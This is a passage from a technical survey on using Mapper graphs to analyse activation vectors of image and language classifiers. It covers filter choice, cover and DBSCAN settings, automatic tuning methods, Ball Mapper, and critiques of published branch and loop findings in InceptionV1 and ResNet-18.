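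A trained classifier is likely to produce something like this in its last layers. The final layer usually scores class k as w_k·a + b_k, where a is the activation vector and w_k is that class's list of weights. Training therefore favors vectors that point along their own class's weights, and lengthening such a vector widens the gap between the scores.

A star-shaped graph shows that the long vectors form separate groups, and that chains of overlapping clusters connect these groups to the short vectors. If the arms contain different classes, the layer separates those classes, at least among inputs with a strong response.

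The hub is weaker evidence, since a node can mix classes simply because its vectors are short. Any two vectors of length r or less are at most 2r apart, whatever their directions. Rathore and colleagues used an ε of 1,330 for one set of graphs of layer 4c, so any two vectors shorter than 665 count as neighbours there. If no entry is negative, as after max(0, z), the limit rises to about 940. Below that length, a node can mix classes even if the inputs share no feature and the network does not first recognise something general and then decide between classes. A fork at a much greater length is harder to explain this way.

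The arms may also simply reflect differences in image contrast. In a network with no bias terms and only max(0, z) between its layers, halving an image's contrast (multiplying every input by one half) halves every activation vector. Photographs at different contrasts then produce rays even in an untrained network.

The rays account fits some of the published branches. Rathore and colleagues used PCA to plot the vectors from the leg and face branch in InceptionV1 and, separately, those from a branch among vehicle parts. In both plots, the two arms lay along distinct directions. Rathore and colleagues suggest that the layer is particularly well trained to identify certain directions. If a branch contains only two such rays, clustering the vectors by cosine distance would find the same groups without Mapper. The hub would also disappear, because cosine distance keeps the rays apart however short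 the vectors are. Mapper could add to this by showing a chain of intermediate inputs between two groups. An analyst can look for such a chain by scaling all vectors to length 1 and slicing them with a different filter.

### Using two filters at once

With two filters, overlapping rectangles replace the intervals, as in the doughnut example. Singh and colleagues also suggest filters that take values on a circle, covered by overlapping arcs. A circular filter would suit an angle, such as the orientation of an edge, because 359° and 1° would be neighbours.

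A second filter makes loops harder to count. Four rectangles can overlap at a corner, so four clusters can share one point. The six edges between them make the formula give 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 loops, even though the clusters enclose nothing. Only the full nerve gives the correct count. Hexagons reduce the problem because they can be arranged, as Singh and colleagues describe, so that at most three overlap at any point.

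Using two filters also makes the slices much smaller. If 300,000 vectors are spread evenly, 70 intervals with 30% overlap put about 6,100 in each slice, but 70 × 70 rectangles with the same overlap put only about 120 in each. Rair and colleagues used 20 intervals per filter for pairs, instead of the 40 they used for single filters. In the graphs for all five pairs they tried, at least 95.9% of the components were nearly uniform in the model's predictions, much as with single filters. However, two of the pairs have identical figures in all nine entries of the results table, so they may not be independent checks.

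### Learned filters

An analyst can compute a filter from the data instead of choosing one by hand. Singh and colleagues already did this for the doughnut surface by connecting nearby points and using eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian that vary slowly along the connections. Mike and Perea (2018) developed versions of these functions that stay consistent across scales, and used them with Mapper to find stable flare-like structures. *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations* (2026) lists learned representations and PCA among the sources of filters.

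Oulhaj, Carrière and Michel (2024), in *Differentiable Mapper For Topological Optimization Of Data Representation*, go further and train the filter on a target for the graph itself. The usual training method, gradient descent, needs small changes in the filter to have small effects. In ordinary Mapper, a point is either inside an interval or outside it, so a small change can suddenly add or remove an edge. Their Soft Mapper assigns points to intervals at random. A point inside an interval always belongs to it, and a point at distance u beyond the edge belongs with probability

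exp(1 − 1/(1 − (u/δ)²))

which falls smoothly from 1 at the edge to 0 at distance δ. Each random assignment gives one Mapper graph. The program measures how large a range of filter values each component, branch and loop covers, converts these sizes into a loss, and adjusts the filter to reduce the average loss.

Oulhaj and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this process converges to a filter that small changes no longer improve, though not necessarily to the best one. They tested it on 3D shapes and on gene activity in single cells, not on neural networks. For activation vectors, the main danger is that a loss that rewards large branches may well lead the search to a filter that shows them even in noise. A fair test therefore has to run the same search on data with no branches.

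### Labels and outputs as filters

A filter built from class labels can cause the separation between classes that appears in a Mapper graph. Suppose the filter is 0 for every ship and 1 for every frog. With two or more intervals, no interval contains both values, so no node holds both classes and no edge joins them. Mapper then separates the classes perfectly even if the activation vectors are random. *Skeletal Prototypes on Iterative Nerve Expansions* builds a separate Mapper graph for each class, so edges between classes are also absent by design.

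Class probability has a milder version of the same problem. With two classes, the prediction changes at 0.5. If the overlap is below 50%, at most two intervals contain that value, so every other slice holds a single predicted class regardless of the layer's activations. The filter does not determine how inputs cluster within a slice, so one can still use the graph to examine whether the inputs near 0.5 form one cluster or several.

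Rair and colleagues provide a useful comparison. They trained RoBERTa-Large to recognise offensive tweets and took one vector per tweet from the last layer. For one filter they projected each vector onto the line between the average non-offensive vector μ₀ and the average offensive vector μ₁:

f(x) = x·(μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

The averages came from training tweets and the graphs from test tweets, so the test labels did not enter the filter. Two other filters were projections onto random directions, which contain no label information. All the graphs used 40 intervals with 30% overlap and HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that adapts to local density. The middle columns give the percentage of components in which more than 90% of the points had the same label, with the tweets grouped by how many of the five annotators agreed.

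| Filter | 3 of 5 agreed | 4 of 5 agreed | All agreed | Points discarded as noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 40.0 | 50.0 | 82.9 | 20–27% |
| First principal component | 42.5 | 60.6 | 89.8 | 20–27% |
| Eccentricity | 28.6 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 2–4% |
| L2 norm | 15.4 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 6–9% |
| Random direction 1 | 36.4 | 79.2 | 95.2 | 8–11% |
| Random direction 2 | 26.3 | 55.6 | 72.7 | 6–7% |

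The label-based filter did not produce unusually pure components, since one random direction gave a higher percentage of pure components in two of the three groups. But the two random directions differ from each other by 10 to 24 percentage points, so two draws are too few for a firm baseline. The lowest percentage for the norm, 15.4%, is what 2 pure components out of 13 would give, and counts that small are also not enough to rank the filters.

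The last column shows that the class-average filter discarded 20–27% of the tweets, against 6–11% for the random directions. According to Rair and colleagues, the discarded tweets are more often ambiguous or close to the boundary between classes. Dropping them makes the classes look further apart than they are. The first principal component discarded just as many, although its formula uses no labels. Training on the labels has probably made the difference between the classes the main direction of variation, so PCA finds nearly the same direction. A stricter comparison would use many random directions, repeat the class-average filter with shuffled training labels, and report the number of discarded tweets alongside the purity.

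## Choosing the cover and the clustering rule

After picking a filter, the analyst must set four numbers: how many intervals cover the filter's range (n), how far neighbouring intervals overlap (p), and DBSCAN's radius ε and minimum point count minPts. None of them comes from the network. Changing any one of them can create or destroy a loop in the graph, even for the 12-point circle, where we know the right answer.

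### Seven settings for one circle

The table shows results for different values of the four settings, with the circle and the height filter unchanged. The top row repeats the earlier settings that gave a ring of four nodes.

| n | p | ε | minPts | Nodes | Edges | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.6 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
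| 4 | 30% | 0.6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The overlap controls which clusters share points. At 10%, as before, the overlaps contain no points and the graph has no edges. The ring appears when p reaches about 15%, because the lowest interval then extends up to the points at 195° and 345°, and the highest extends down to those at 15° and 165°. The ring stays intact until about 70%. Past that, the lower and upper arcs share points, so a fifth edge joins them across the ring and raises the loop count to two.

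Adding intervals makes each one shorter. With 30% overlap, a fourth interval cuts the length from 0.83 to 0.65. The overlaps again contain no points, so the graph splits into six isolated nodes.

With too few intervals, the loop disappears for another reason. Two intervals with 50% overlap each contain eight points in a single cluster. The clusters share one pair of points on the left side of the circle and another on the right, but Mapper draws at most one edge between two nodes, so both pairs produce the same edge. Carrière, Michel and Oudot (2017), in *Statistical analysis and parameter selection for Mapper*, mention a variant called MultiNerve Mapper, which would keep this loop because it draws a separate edge for each connected piece of the overlap.

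A radius of 2 merges the left and right clusters in the middle slice, since the points at 195° and 345° are 1.93 apart. The graph becomes a chain of three nodes. Any ε between 0.52 and 1.93 gives the ring, but the range that works may be narrower for real activation vectors.

The last row shows a less obvious failure. On the whole circle, every point has three points within 0.6, counting itself, so DBSCAN with minPts = 3 would discard nothing. But Mapper runs DBSCAN separately in each slice. In the middle slice, each point has only one neighbour, so DBSCAN discards all four points as noise. The lower and upper arcs remain, but nothing connects them. Shorter intervals act a little like a higher minPts because they separate points from some of their neighbours.

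*MOUNTAINEER* (2024), which describes a visual tool for comparing explanations of individual predictions, explains how the cover generally affects the graph for larger data sets. Many intervals or little overlap can produce a loosely connected graph with a large number of nodes. Too few intervals produce very few nodes, and too much overlap produces too many edges.

Yan and colleagues show how n affects graphs of real activation vectors. They fine-tuned BERT to label the relation that a word such as "from" or "my" expresses in its sentence, then built three graphs from the same final-layer vectors. With 20 intervals, words labelled as social relations, originators and agents appear in one component. With 50, the originators split off, and with 80 the three labels separate almost completely. A component may therefore mix labels only because the intervals are long, not because the model confuses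 those labels.

### Settings used on activation vectors

The activation studies mostly set the cover by hand. Purvine and colleagues tuned n, p and minPts manually, and Yan and colleagues say that n and p are usually tuned by hand. The table also includes a hand-tuned graph from *G-Mapper* (Alvarado, Belton and colleagues, 2023), which used it as a reference for testing an automatic method.

| Study | Vectors | n | p | minPts | ε |
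|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathore and colleagues | InceptionV1, nine layers | 70 | 20%, 30% or 50% | 5 | 1,000 throughout, or 260 to 1,750 by layer |
| Purvine and colleagues | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, six layers | 40 | 25% | 5 | 2.50 to 12.41 by layer and sampling rule |
| Purvine and colleagues | Four ImageNet classifiers, last layer | 40 | 25% | 5 | 25 to 56 by network and sampling rule |
| Alvarado and colleagues | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, last layer | 70 | 35% | 5 | 2 |

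For BERT, Rathore and colleagues used 80 or 100 intervals with 30% or 40% overlap. Their two examples from the last layer of ResNet-18 use different covers. The branch between horses and deer comes from a graph with 40 intervals and 20% overlap, and the branch between frogs and cats comes from one with 100 intervals and 40% overlap. Building each graph with the other's settings would show whether both branches appear under both covers. Rathore and colleagues acknowledge the danger that users may adjust the settings until the graph matches what they hoped to find.

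The values of ε cannot carry over from one project to another, because a radius is meaningful only relative to the distances in its own point cloud. Rathore and colleagues used 260 for 300,000 vectors from the last InceptionV1 layer they studied. Purvine and colleagues used 25 for randomly sampled vectors from PyTorch's pre-trained version of the network, with a much smaller set of images.

### The elbow rule for ε

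Both image studies chose ε with the elbow rule, which goes back to the paper that introduced DBSCAN in 1996:

1. Set k equal to minPts, which is 5 in these studies.
2. For every vector in the layer, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and plot them as a curve.
4. Find the elbow, where a long and fairly flat stretch turns steeply upward, and use the distance at that point as ε.

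A vector to the left of the elbow has at least k others within ε, so DBSCAN treats it as part of a dense region. A vector to the right has fewer, and DBSCAN discards it unless it lies within ε of a dense region.

Suppose we add a 13th point to the circle from earlier, three units from the centre and level with it, and take k = 2. Each original point is 0.52 from its second-nearest neighbour, while the new point is 2.05 from its second-nearest. The sorted curve is flat for 12 points and then jumps, so a radius just above 0.52, such as 0.6, keeps the circle and leaves out the stray point.

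With hundreds of thousands of activation vectors, the curve may bend gradually, and two people could reasonably read different values from it. Rathore and colleagues computed it in only about five minutes per layer on a four-core computer, using a program that finds nearest neighbours approximately.

Another problem is that the rule measures neighbours across the whole layer, while DBSCAN looks for them only within one slice. When the filter is the norm, two vectors at distance ε can differ in filter value by as much as ε. If the intervals are shorter than ε, some of a vector's neighbours fall outside its slice, and DBSCAN discards more vectors than expected from the curve.

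### One radius for all layers, or one for each

Rathore and colleagues published graphs made both ways. They estimated the fixed radius of 1,000 from the distances between vectors in the middle layer. The table compares it with the elbow value for each layer.

| Layer | 3a | 3b | 4a | 4b | 4c | 4d | 4e | 5a | 5b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow ε | 830 | 1,070 | 1,750 | 1,630 | 1,330 | 980 | 775 | 790 | 260 |
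| 1,000 ÷ elbow ε | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

The fixed radius, ε = 1,000, is almost four times the elbow value in layer 5b, so it tends to merge groups that are separate at the elbow value. In layer 4a it is just over half the elbow value, so it tends to break groups up and discard more vectors. Comparing the two layers at this radius could suggest that the network separates its inputs in 4a and brings them back together in 5b, when the only difference is the typical size of the activation values.

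Using a separate radius for each layer removes this problem. If a layer multiplied all its vectors by ten, the elbow value would also grow tenfold, and the graph would stay the same. But the graphs then no longer show whether one layer's vectors are closer together than another's, because each graph is drawn relative to its own layer's spacing. Finding that out requires comparing the radii or the distances directly.

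The elbow value also depends on the sampling rule. For layer 15 of ResNet-18, Purvine and colleagues used an ε of 2.50 when they kept every grid position, 4.22 for one random position per image, and 8.50 for the position with the most foreground. They found the classes easier to tell apart in the foreground graph than in the other two. Because both the sampling rule and ε changed, the graphs alone can't show how much each contributed. A graph of the foreground vectors at ε = 4.22 would help separate the two effects.

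When Purvine and colleagues added noise to the images, they kept the radii from the clean images. This simplifies the comparison, because any change in the graph must come from the vectors. If the noise spreads the vectors out, though, the graph could change because DBSCAN discards more of them.

### What DBSCAN discards

Alvarado and colleagues remove the points that DBSCAN labels as noise, arguing that they contribute little to a data set's overall structure. This is reasonable for stray measurements but less clearly so for activation vectors, because inputs that fall between two classes may also be rare. If a small number of ambiguous images connect cats to dogs, DBSCAN may label them as noise, and removing them could leave cats and dogs in separate components.

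The discarded share can be large, and it reached 27% in Rair and colleagues' study of offensive tweets. Rathore and colleagues don't report the share for the 300,000 vectors behind their InceptionV1 graphs, so readers can't tell how much of each layer the graphs represent.

To report the share of discarded vectors, an analyst should count the vectors that appear in no node. A vector in an overlap belongs to two slices, so DBSCAN can discard it in one and keep it in the other. It also helps to report the share separately for each class and each slice. Slices at the ends of the filter's range often hold few vectors, and a slice with fewer than minPts vectors adds no nodes to the graph.

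### Equal lengths or equal numbers of points

The alternative to intervals of equal length is a balanced cover, which giotto-tda offers. The user chooses the number of intervals, n, and the program places them so that each contains the same number of points.

A rough calculation shows how different the two covers can be. Suppose the norms of 300,000 vectors are normally distributed and extend 4.5 standard deviations either side of the mean. With 70 equal intervals and 30% overlap, each interval is about 0.18 standard deviations long. A middle slice holds about 22,000 vectors, and a slice three standard deviations out holds about 240. In a balanced cover with the same number of intervals and overlap, every slice holds about 6,100 vectors. Its middle intervals are only about 0.05 standard deviations long, while its outermost intervals are nearly 2.5.

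In the crowded middle, balancing breaks up the huge nodes that Rathore and colleagues found hard to interpret. It also saves time, because a slice of 22,000 vectors has about 13 times as many pairs as one of 6,100.

A balanced cover loses detail among the long vectors. It hides any loop that lies within the long outermost interval. If the classes lie along separate rays, the gaps between them are widest among the longest vectors, but a balanced cover squeezes that whole stretch into one or two nodes per class, so the branches become short and easy to overlook. The thin slices in the middle also cut through more neighbourhoods, which can cause DBSCAN to discard more vectors there. Neither cover is better in general, but a branch that appears in both is more convincing than one that depends on the choice of cover.

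### Automatic rules

The usual advice is to try many combinations of settings and keep those that give stable graphs. *MOUNTAINEER* automates this search, and *A numerical measure of the instability of Mapper-type algorithms* (2019) defines a score for finding ranges of settings where the output is reliable. Carrière and colleagues object that stability of this kind comes with no statistical guarantee. They instead derive the settings from the data, for a version of Mapper that joins all points within a distance δ of each other and has no minPts. For a cloud X of N points, their rule works as follows:

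1. Draw a subsample S of N/(log N)^(1+β) points, where β is a small positive number. With β = 0.01, a cloud of 300,000 gives about 23,200 points.
2. Measure how far the farthest point of the cloud lies from its nearest point in the subsample, and use that distance as δ:

   δ = max over x in X of ( min over y in S of d(x, y) )

3. Find V(δ), the largest difference in filter value between any two points at most δ apart.
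4. Choose an overlap p between 1/3 and 1/2, and make the interval length l slightly greater than V(δ)/p.

The last step makes the width of each overlap, p·l, greater than the largest jump in filter value between neighbours. Any two neighbours then share at least one slice, so Mapper can't lose a connection by cutting between them.

The guarantee applies to large samples, so it does not cover the 12-point circle. With δ = 0.6, neighbouring points differ in height by up to 0.52. The rule would require three equal intervals to overlap by more than 51%, which exceeds its own upper limit. Two equal intervals with 45% overlap satisfy the rule, but the resulting graph has two nodes and one edge, so it misses the loop.

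The definition of δ is also a problem for activation vectors because δ depends on the most isolated vector in the layer, whereas the elbow rule largely ignores such vectors. A single outlier can make δ so large that separate clusters merge, unless the subsample happens to include that outlier. Rathore and colleagues considered the δ rule but decided against it because they could not check its assumptions about how the vectors are distributed.

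G-Mapper, the method of Alvarado and colleagues, learns the cover by splitting intervals. It starts with one interval that covers all the filter values and applies the Anderson–Darling test, which measures how far a set of numbers departs from a normal distribution. If the statistic is above a threshold, the program fits two overlapping bell curves to the values, with averages m₁ < m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. It then replaces the interval from a to b with two:

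- from a to m₁ + (1 + g)·(m₂ − m₁)·σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂)
- from m₂ − (1 + g)·(m₂ − m₁)·σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂) to b

The parameter g sets how much the two intervals overlap, but neither can extend past the mean of the other's curve. The program repeats the test on each new interval until no result exceeds the threshold.

In their demonstration, Alvarado and colleagues sample a circle densely and use the horizontal coordinate as the filter. The whole range scores 32.09, above the threshold of 10, so the program splits it. The left part then scores 3.30 and stays whole, while the right part scores 10.64 and is split again. This gives three intervals and the correct graph, a ring of four nodes. But with a threshold of 11, the program would have stopped at two intervals, and the graph would have been a single edge.

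Alvarado and colleagues also tested G-Mapper on activation vectors from the last layer of ResNet-18, for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It produced 33 intervals, while the hand-tuned graph used 70. Both graphs separate the ten classes and link cars with trucks, cats with dogs, and planes with birds. An older splitting method, Multipass BIC, produced 22 intervals, and its graph separated the classes but did not show the links between them. Alvarado and colleagues judged these matches by eye. A match with a hand-tuned graph shows only that G-Mapper can reproduce what an experienced user would have chosen.

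G-Mapper's user still sets g and the threshold, so there are as many numbers to choose as before, although *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique* describes the method as learning both the number of intervals and their overlap. The threshold varied between data sets, from 1.35 for COVID-19 records to 15 for points on a Klein bottle, and was 9 for the activation vectors. A statistic of about 1 is enough to reject a normal distribution at the 1% level, so the threshold serves more to set the amount of detail than to test significance. The statistic also grows in proportion to the number of points if the distribution keeps its shape, so a threshold of 9 would probably produce many more intervals with 300,000 vectors than with 10,000. Because the curve fitting starts from partly random values, two runs with the same settings can give different graphs.

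A deeper problem is that we can't infer the shape of the cloud from a normal distribution of filter values. The distribution of norms in InceptionV1 is roughly bell-shaped. If a layer's norms were exactly normal, G-Mapper would probably keep a single interval and return a graph with no edges, even if the layer contained branches or loops.

### Several scales at once

Multiscale Mapper, which Dey, Mémoli and Wang introduced in 2016, uses a sequence of covers, from fine to coarse, instead of a single cover. Every interval lies inside an interval of the next cover, and every cluster lies inside a cluster at the next scale, so the analyst can follow a component or loop from graph to graph. Persistent homology records the scales at which each one appears and vanishes, which shows whether a loop lasts through a wide range of covers or depends on a particular value of n.

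Yan and colleagues use the phrase "multiscale mapper" in a simpler sense, for their three graphs with 20, 50 and 80 intervals. They interpret each graph separately and leave direct comparison across scales to future work. Such a series is easy to produce and worth publishing, but it does not by itself show which node in one graph corresponds to which in another.

### Ball Mapper

Ball Mapper, which Paweł Dłotko introduced in 2019, needs no filter, no intervals and no clustering algorithm. Its only setting is a radius ε:

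1. Pick any point that no ball covers yet and make it a centre.
2. Draw a ball around it that contains every point within distance ε.
3. Repeat until the balls cover every point.
4. Make each ball a node, and draw an edge between two nodes if their balls share a point.

On the 12-point circle with ε = 0.6, each ball contains a point and its two neighbours. If we start at 15° and take the next uncovered point each time, the centres are 15°, 75°, 135°, 195°, 255° and 315°. Neighbouring balls share one point, so the graph is a ring of six nodes. The method finds this loop even when the circle is centred on the origin, where Mapper with the norm as its filter returns a single node.

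The order of the points matters, though. With the same data and radius but centres at 15°, 105°, 195° and 285°, the four balls cover all 12 points without sharing any, and the graph has four isolated nodes. Anyone using Ball Mapper should shuffle the points and run it several times.

Ball Mapper keeps every activation vector, so an isolated one gets its own ball. This avoids hiding ambiguous inputs, but it can fill the drawing with tiny nodes. In a crowded region, a single ball may hold thousands of vectors. A ball can also contain two separate groups, since no clustering step divides them. Because three balls can easily share a point, the analyst needs the full nerve to count loops correctly.

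Without a filter, the graph also has no built-in direction, so the analyst has to colour the nodes afterwards by a quantity such as the norm and check whether it changes along a branch.

Yan and colleagues ran ordinary Mapper and Ball Mapper on the final layer of their fine-tuned BERT, with the same ε. Both grouped the words mostly by label, but the connections inside each component were more complicated with Ball Mapper. Yan and colleagues mainly use ordinary Mapper, citing its stronger theoretical foundations and its established use on language models. *Cover Learning for Large-Scale Topology Representation* (2025) argues that existing consistency results can extend to Ball Mapper, and that Ball Mapper can recover higher-dimensional features, such as enclosed hollows, that Mapper with one filter cannot. The two positions are compatible because the theory for ordinary Mapper concerns how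 well it approximates the Reeb graph of a chosen filter, while the theory for Ball Mapper concerns the shape of the point cloud.

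## What Mapper graphs of image classifiers show

Rathore and colleagues searched the graphs of a classifier with 1,000 output classes for individual branches and loops. Purvine and colleagues worked with ten classes at a time and checked whether the classes occupy separate parts of the graph, and from which layer on. *Visualizing and Analyzing the Topology of Neuron Activations in Deep Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applied the same kind of graph to networks trained to withstand deliberately altered images. Bei Wang is an author of all three studies. The networks are convolutional designs published between 2012 and 2016, plus one simple fully connected network. None of the studies includes a vision transformer, which processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens, so the results may not carry over to that design.

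### What a node contains

InceptionV1 has nine blocks called inception modules, labeled 3a to 5b. Rathore and colleagues took their 300,000 randomly sampled vectors from the last layer of each.

To help users find out what the vectors in a node have in common, the *TopoAct* tool lists the node's three most common classes with their percentages and shows up to five photographs from each. It also shows synthetic pictures, called activation images, which suggest what sort of patch would produce a given vector.

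The class names can be weak evidence when there are 1,000 classes. If labels were scattered at random, the top three classes in a node of 398 vectors would typically have only three or four vectors each. Rathore and colleagues name the top classes in their descriptions of the branches but don't give the percentages. The photographs are also ambiguous, because each vector comes from one position in the image and the viewer has to guess which part of the scene mattered.

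To make an activation image for a vector v, the program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step. If h is the vector that the network produces for the current picture, the program tries to maximize

(h·v)^(k+1) / (‖h‖‖v‖)^k = (h·v) × (cos θ)^k

where θ is the angle between h and v, and k sets how much the angle counts. The first factor rewards a strong response along v, and the second penalizes any part of h that points elsewhere. Before each step the program also shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly, so that the result doesn't depend on the exact placement of a few pixels.

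Changing the length of v only multiplies this objective by a constant, so two vectors that point the same way have the same ideal image, whatever their norms. Activation images therefore can't show the norm, which is what the filter measures. The images should hardly change along a branch that follows a single ray from the origin.

The program also makes one picture for the average of all the vectors in a node. If the node contains two distinct groups of vectors, their average lies between them, and the picture may blend features that never occur together in a photograph. Rathore and colleagues acknowledge that some of these pictures are too abstract to interpret.

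### Branches in InceptionV1

Rathore and colleagues describe two branches and two loops in addition to the branch between legs and faces. All four come from graphs with 70 intervals and 30% overlap.

| Structure | Layer | ε used | Elbow value of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird–mammal branch | 5a | 1,000 | 790 |
| Wheel–tread branch | 4c | 1,330 | 1,330 |
| Loop of dog and fox parts | 4d | 1,000 | 980 |
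| Loop of bird parts | 5a | 790 | 790 |

The bird–mammal branch divides at a node that contains both birds, such as oystercatchers, and dogs, such as Brittany spaniels. The clusters along one arm contain mainly birds, including bee eaters, robins and lorikeets. Their activation images resemble a bird's face in profile, with the left eye and beak showing. The colours and textures vary between clusters. The other arm contains dogs, wolves and foxes, and its activation images resemble eyes and snouts.

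The averaged picture at the branching node seems to combine a bird's face seen from the left with a doglike face seen from the right. Averaging could produce this blend from any cluster that contains both birds and dogs, so the picture doesn't show that a single patch triggered both responses. The evidence for this is better at the fork between legs and faces, because photographs of rugby players contain both.

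Every cluster in the wheel–tread branch contains vehicles, such as minibuses, police vans, fire engines and limousines, so class labels alone would not reveal the branch. The activation image for the branching node looks like a dark wheel with a tread pattern. One arm seems to keep the dark round shape and the other the tread-like texture. This interpretation depends on what people see in the images, and the people who named the arms already knew which images came from which arm. A fairer check would be to give the shuffled images to people who haven't seen the graph and count how often they sort the images into the same two groups.

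Rathore and colleagues also examined the largest component of layer 5b as a whole, where two nodes have many neighbours. Square things (envelopes, bath towels), round things (bowls, pasta), pointed things (ties, hammers) and beer bottles surround the first. Vests and breastplates, dough and mashed potato, ladles and ballpoint pens, and milk cans and whiskey jugs surround the second, and the researchers sort these into the same four shapes. They suggest that the layer may repeat one arrangement with different objects, but call this speculative. Coincidence is hard to rule out, because nearly any household object is roughly square, round, pointed or bottle-shaped, so a node with enough neighbours would probably have all four shapes around it.

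People found these examples by exploring the graphs and picking out what looked interesting. Rathore and colleagues say the number of significant branches and loops is relatively small but give no count, so readers can't tell how many branches had no obvious meaning.

### Do the loops show a cycle?

The loop in layer 4d has six clusters, all with dogs and foxes among their top classes. Clockwise around the loop, the activation images seem to show body fur, then fur around a nose, then ears in two clusters, then a mixture of colours and textures with no clear body part, and finally eyes and noses. The mixed cluster also includes Siamese cats and hogs.

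The bird loop in layer 5a has six clusters too. Three resemble bird faces seen from the left, in colours from red through blue to brown. The other three resemble bodies and legs with a feathered texture, though less clearly. One of these contains leopards and jaguars along with partridges and ruffed grouse, apparently because spotted fur and mottled feathers look alike.

The position of the six clusters in the filter range is more informative about these loops than the names of the body parts. At 30% overlap, edges join only clusters in neighbouring slices, so a ring of six clusters covers at most four slices, or about 6% of the range of norms. In a ring that covers four, one cluster at slightly lower norm splits into two chains of two clusters each, which rejoin in one cluster at slightly higher norm. The graph therefore shows only that DBSCAN found two groups instead of one in two neighbouring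 slices.

A small gap in the data is enough to cause this. Suppose the vectors form a solid strip from low to high norm, but a patch in the middle happens to have too few points for DBSCAN. Each of the two slices that cross the patch splits into a left and a right half, and the graph forms a ring around the patch. With more images, the patch might fill up and the ring would collapse into a chain. The risk is greater because these loops, like the branches, consist of relatively small clusters.

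The loop is a cycle in the data only if the region in the middle stays empty as the sample grows and the two sides are much farther apart than ε. Rathore and colleagues checked two of their branches with PCA but report no such check for either loop. The middle could also contain vectors that DBSCAN discarded as noise, which the graph does not show.

An easy way to test the bird loop is to compare its graph with the one containing the bird–mammal branch, which uses the same layer, vectors and cover but has ε = 1,000 instead of 790. Raising ε can only merge clusters or enlarge them (apart from a few points on their borders), so the loop's six clusters must lie inside clusters of the other graph. If the two sides of the loop merge there, raising ε by 27% is enough to remove it. Rathore and colleagues don't say whether the loop survives, although both graphs are in their public demo. The same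 comparison would show little for the dog loop, because the two values of ε differ by only 2%.

The order of body parts doesn't help much to explain the rings either. Both rings include a cluster without a clear body part or with unrelated animals in it, and removing one cluster from a ring leaves an ordinary chain. A loop could possibly follow a route round a dog's head, from ear to eye to nose to fur, since these parts are next to each other. Someone could test this by taking the vector at every grid position in a few photographs of dogs and checking whether neighbouring positions fall in neighbouring clusters of the loop. Random sampling can't show this, because each photograph contributes only one vector.

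The data set may also explain why the loops involve dogs and birds. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than 100 dog breeds and dozens of kinds of bird, so the cloud has far more points to show fine structure among these animals than among teapots, for example. The two loops are closed chains in particular graphs, and it is not yet known whether the vectors themselves form a cycle.

### Horses and deer in ResNet-18

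Rathore and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to find out whether branches also occur in another network. It classified 93.24% of images correctly. In the last layer they examined, a node containing images of both horses and deer splits into one arm for each class. None of the earlier layers shows such a clear split. In another graph of the same layer, a node containing frogs and cats also splits into one arm for each. The researchers note that the two animals have similar postures, although one is an amphibian and the other a mammal.

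Rathore and colleagues interpret the horse–deer branch as showing the layer where the network begins to separate the two classes, and they suggest using this information to fix errors. If two classes separate at some layer but the network still confuses them, a developer could widen the later layers or add more training images of both classes.

They don't report trying this, and it doesn't suit their example well. After the last convolutional layer, a ResNet-18 only averages the vectors over the grid and applies one fully connected layer, so it has no later convolutional layers to widen.

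The claim about where the distinction begins is also too strong. Mapper with a norm filter shows a branch when two classes form separate clusters among vectors of similar length. Two classes could overlap too much for DBSCAN to separate them and still differ in a direction that the next layer uses. Training a simple classifier on each layer's vectors would show more directly how early the information is present. Without such a comparison, a missing branch in an early layer is weak evidence that the network cannot distinguish the classes there.

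It is also difficult to follow one branch from layer to layer. *TopoAct* can show three neighbouring layers side by side and highlight the nodes in which a chosen class is among the top three. Rathore and colleagues leave it to future work to match a particular branching node in one layer to its counterpart in the next.

### Ten classes around a mixed centre

Purvine and colleagues followed up the ResNet-18 result using the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and drew each node as a pie chart of class labels. At layer 16, the last convolutional layer, the centre of the graph consists of nodes with mixed labels and lower norms. Branches lead from there to nodes with a single label and higher norms. The graph looks much the same whether the cloud contains one random position per image or all of them. The earlier the layer, the harder the classes are to tell apart.

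A norm filter tends to produce this star shape when each class lies along its own ray, so the vectors in the mixed centre may be close together only because they are short. The arms are better evidence of separation, but some separation is almost guaranteed at this layer. Only the averaging step and the fully connected layer remain, so an accurate network must already have nearly separated the classes. The images are also the network's training images, but Alvarado and colleagues' graphs of the 10,000 test images separate the ten classes as well, which suggests that the arms don't depend on the network having memorized particular images.

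The graphs of earlier layers could show something less predictable, but they depend on the sampling rule. Purvine and colleagues see notable class branches at layer 15 when they use the position with the most foreground in its receptive field, but the branches are not obvious with random or full sampling. The layer at which two classes seem to separate therefore depends partly on which patches go into the point cloud, which is a problem for the proposed diagnostic use.

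Ballester and colleagues write that the earlier separation is not evident from the experiments. The different values of ε, noted above, also make it hard to attribute the separation to the foreground sampling alone.

Background sampling also shows clear class separation at layers 15 and 16, which is more surprising. Purvine and colleagues conclude that background pixels probably play an important role in separating the classes, which is plausible because water often surrounds ships and sky often surrounds airplanes. But CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and in a standard ResNet-18 the receptive field at these layers covers the whole image from any position, so a vector from a "background" position can also carry information about the object. Painting over the object and rebuilding the graph would help distinguish the two explanations.

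### Noise, other networks and repeated training

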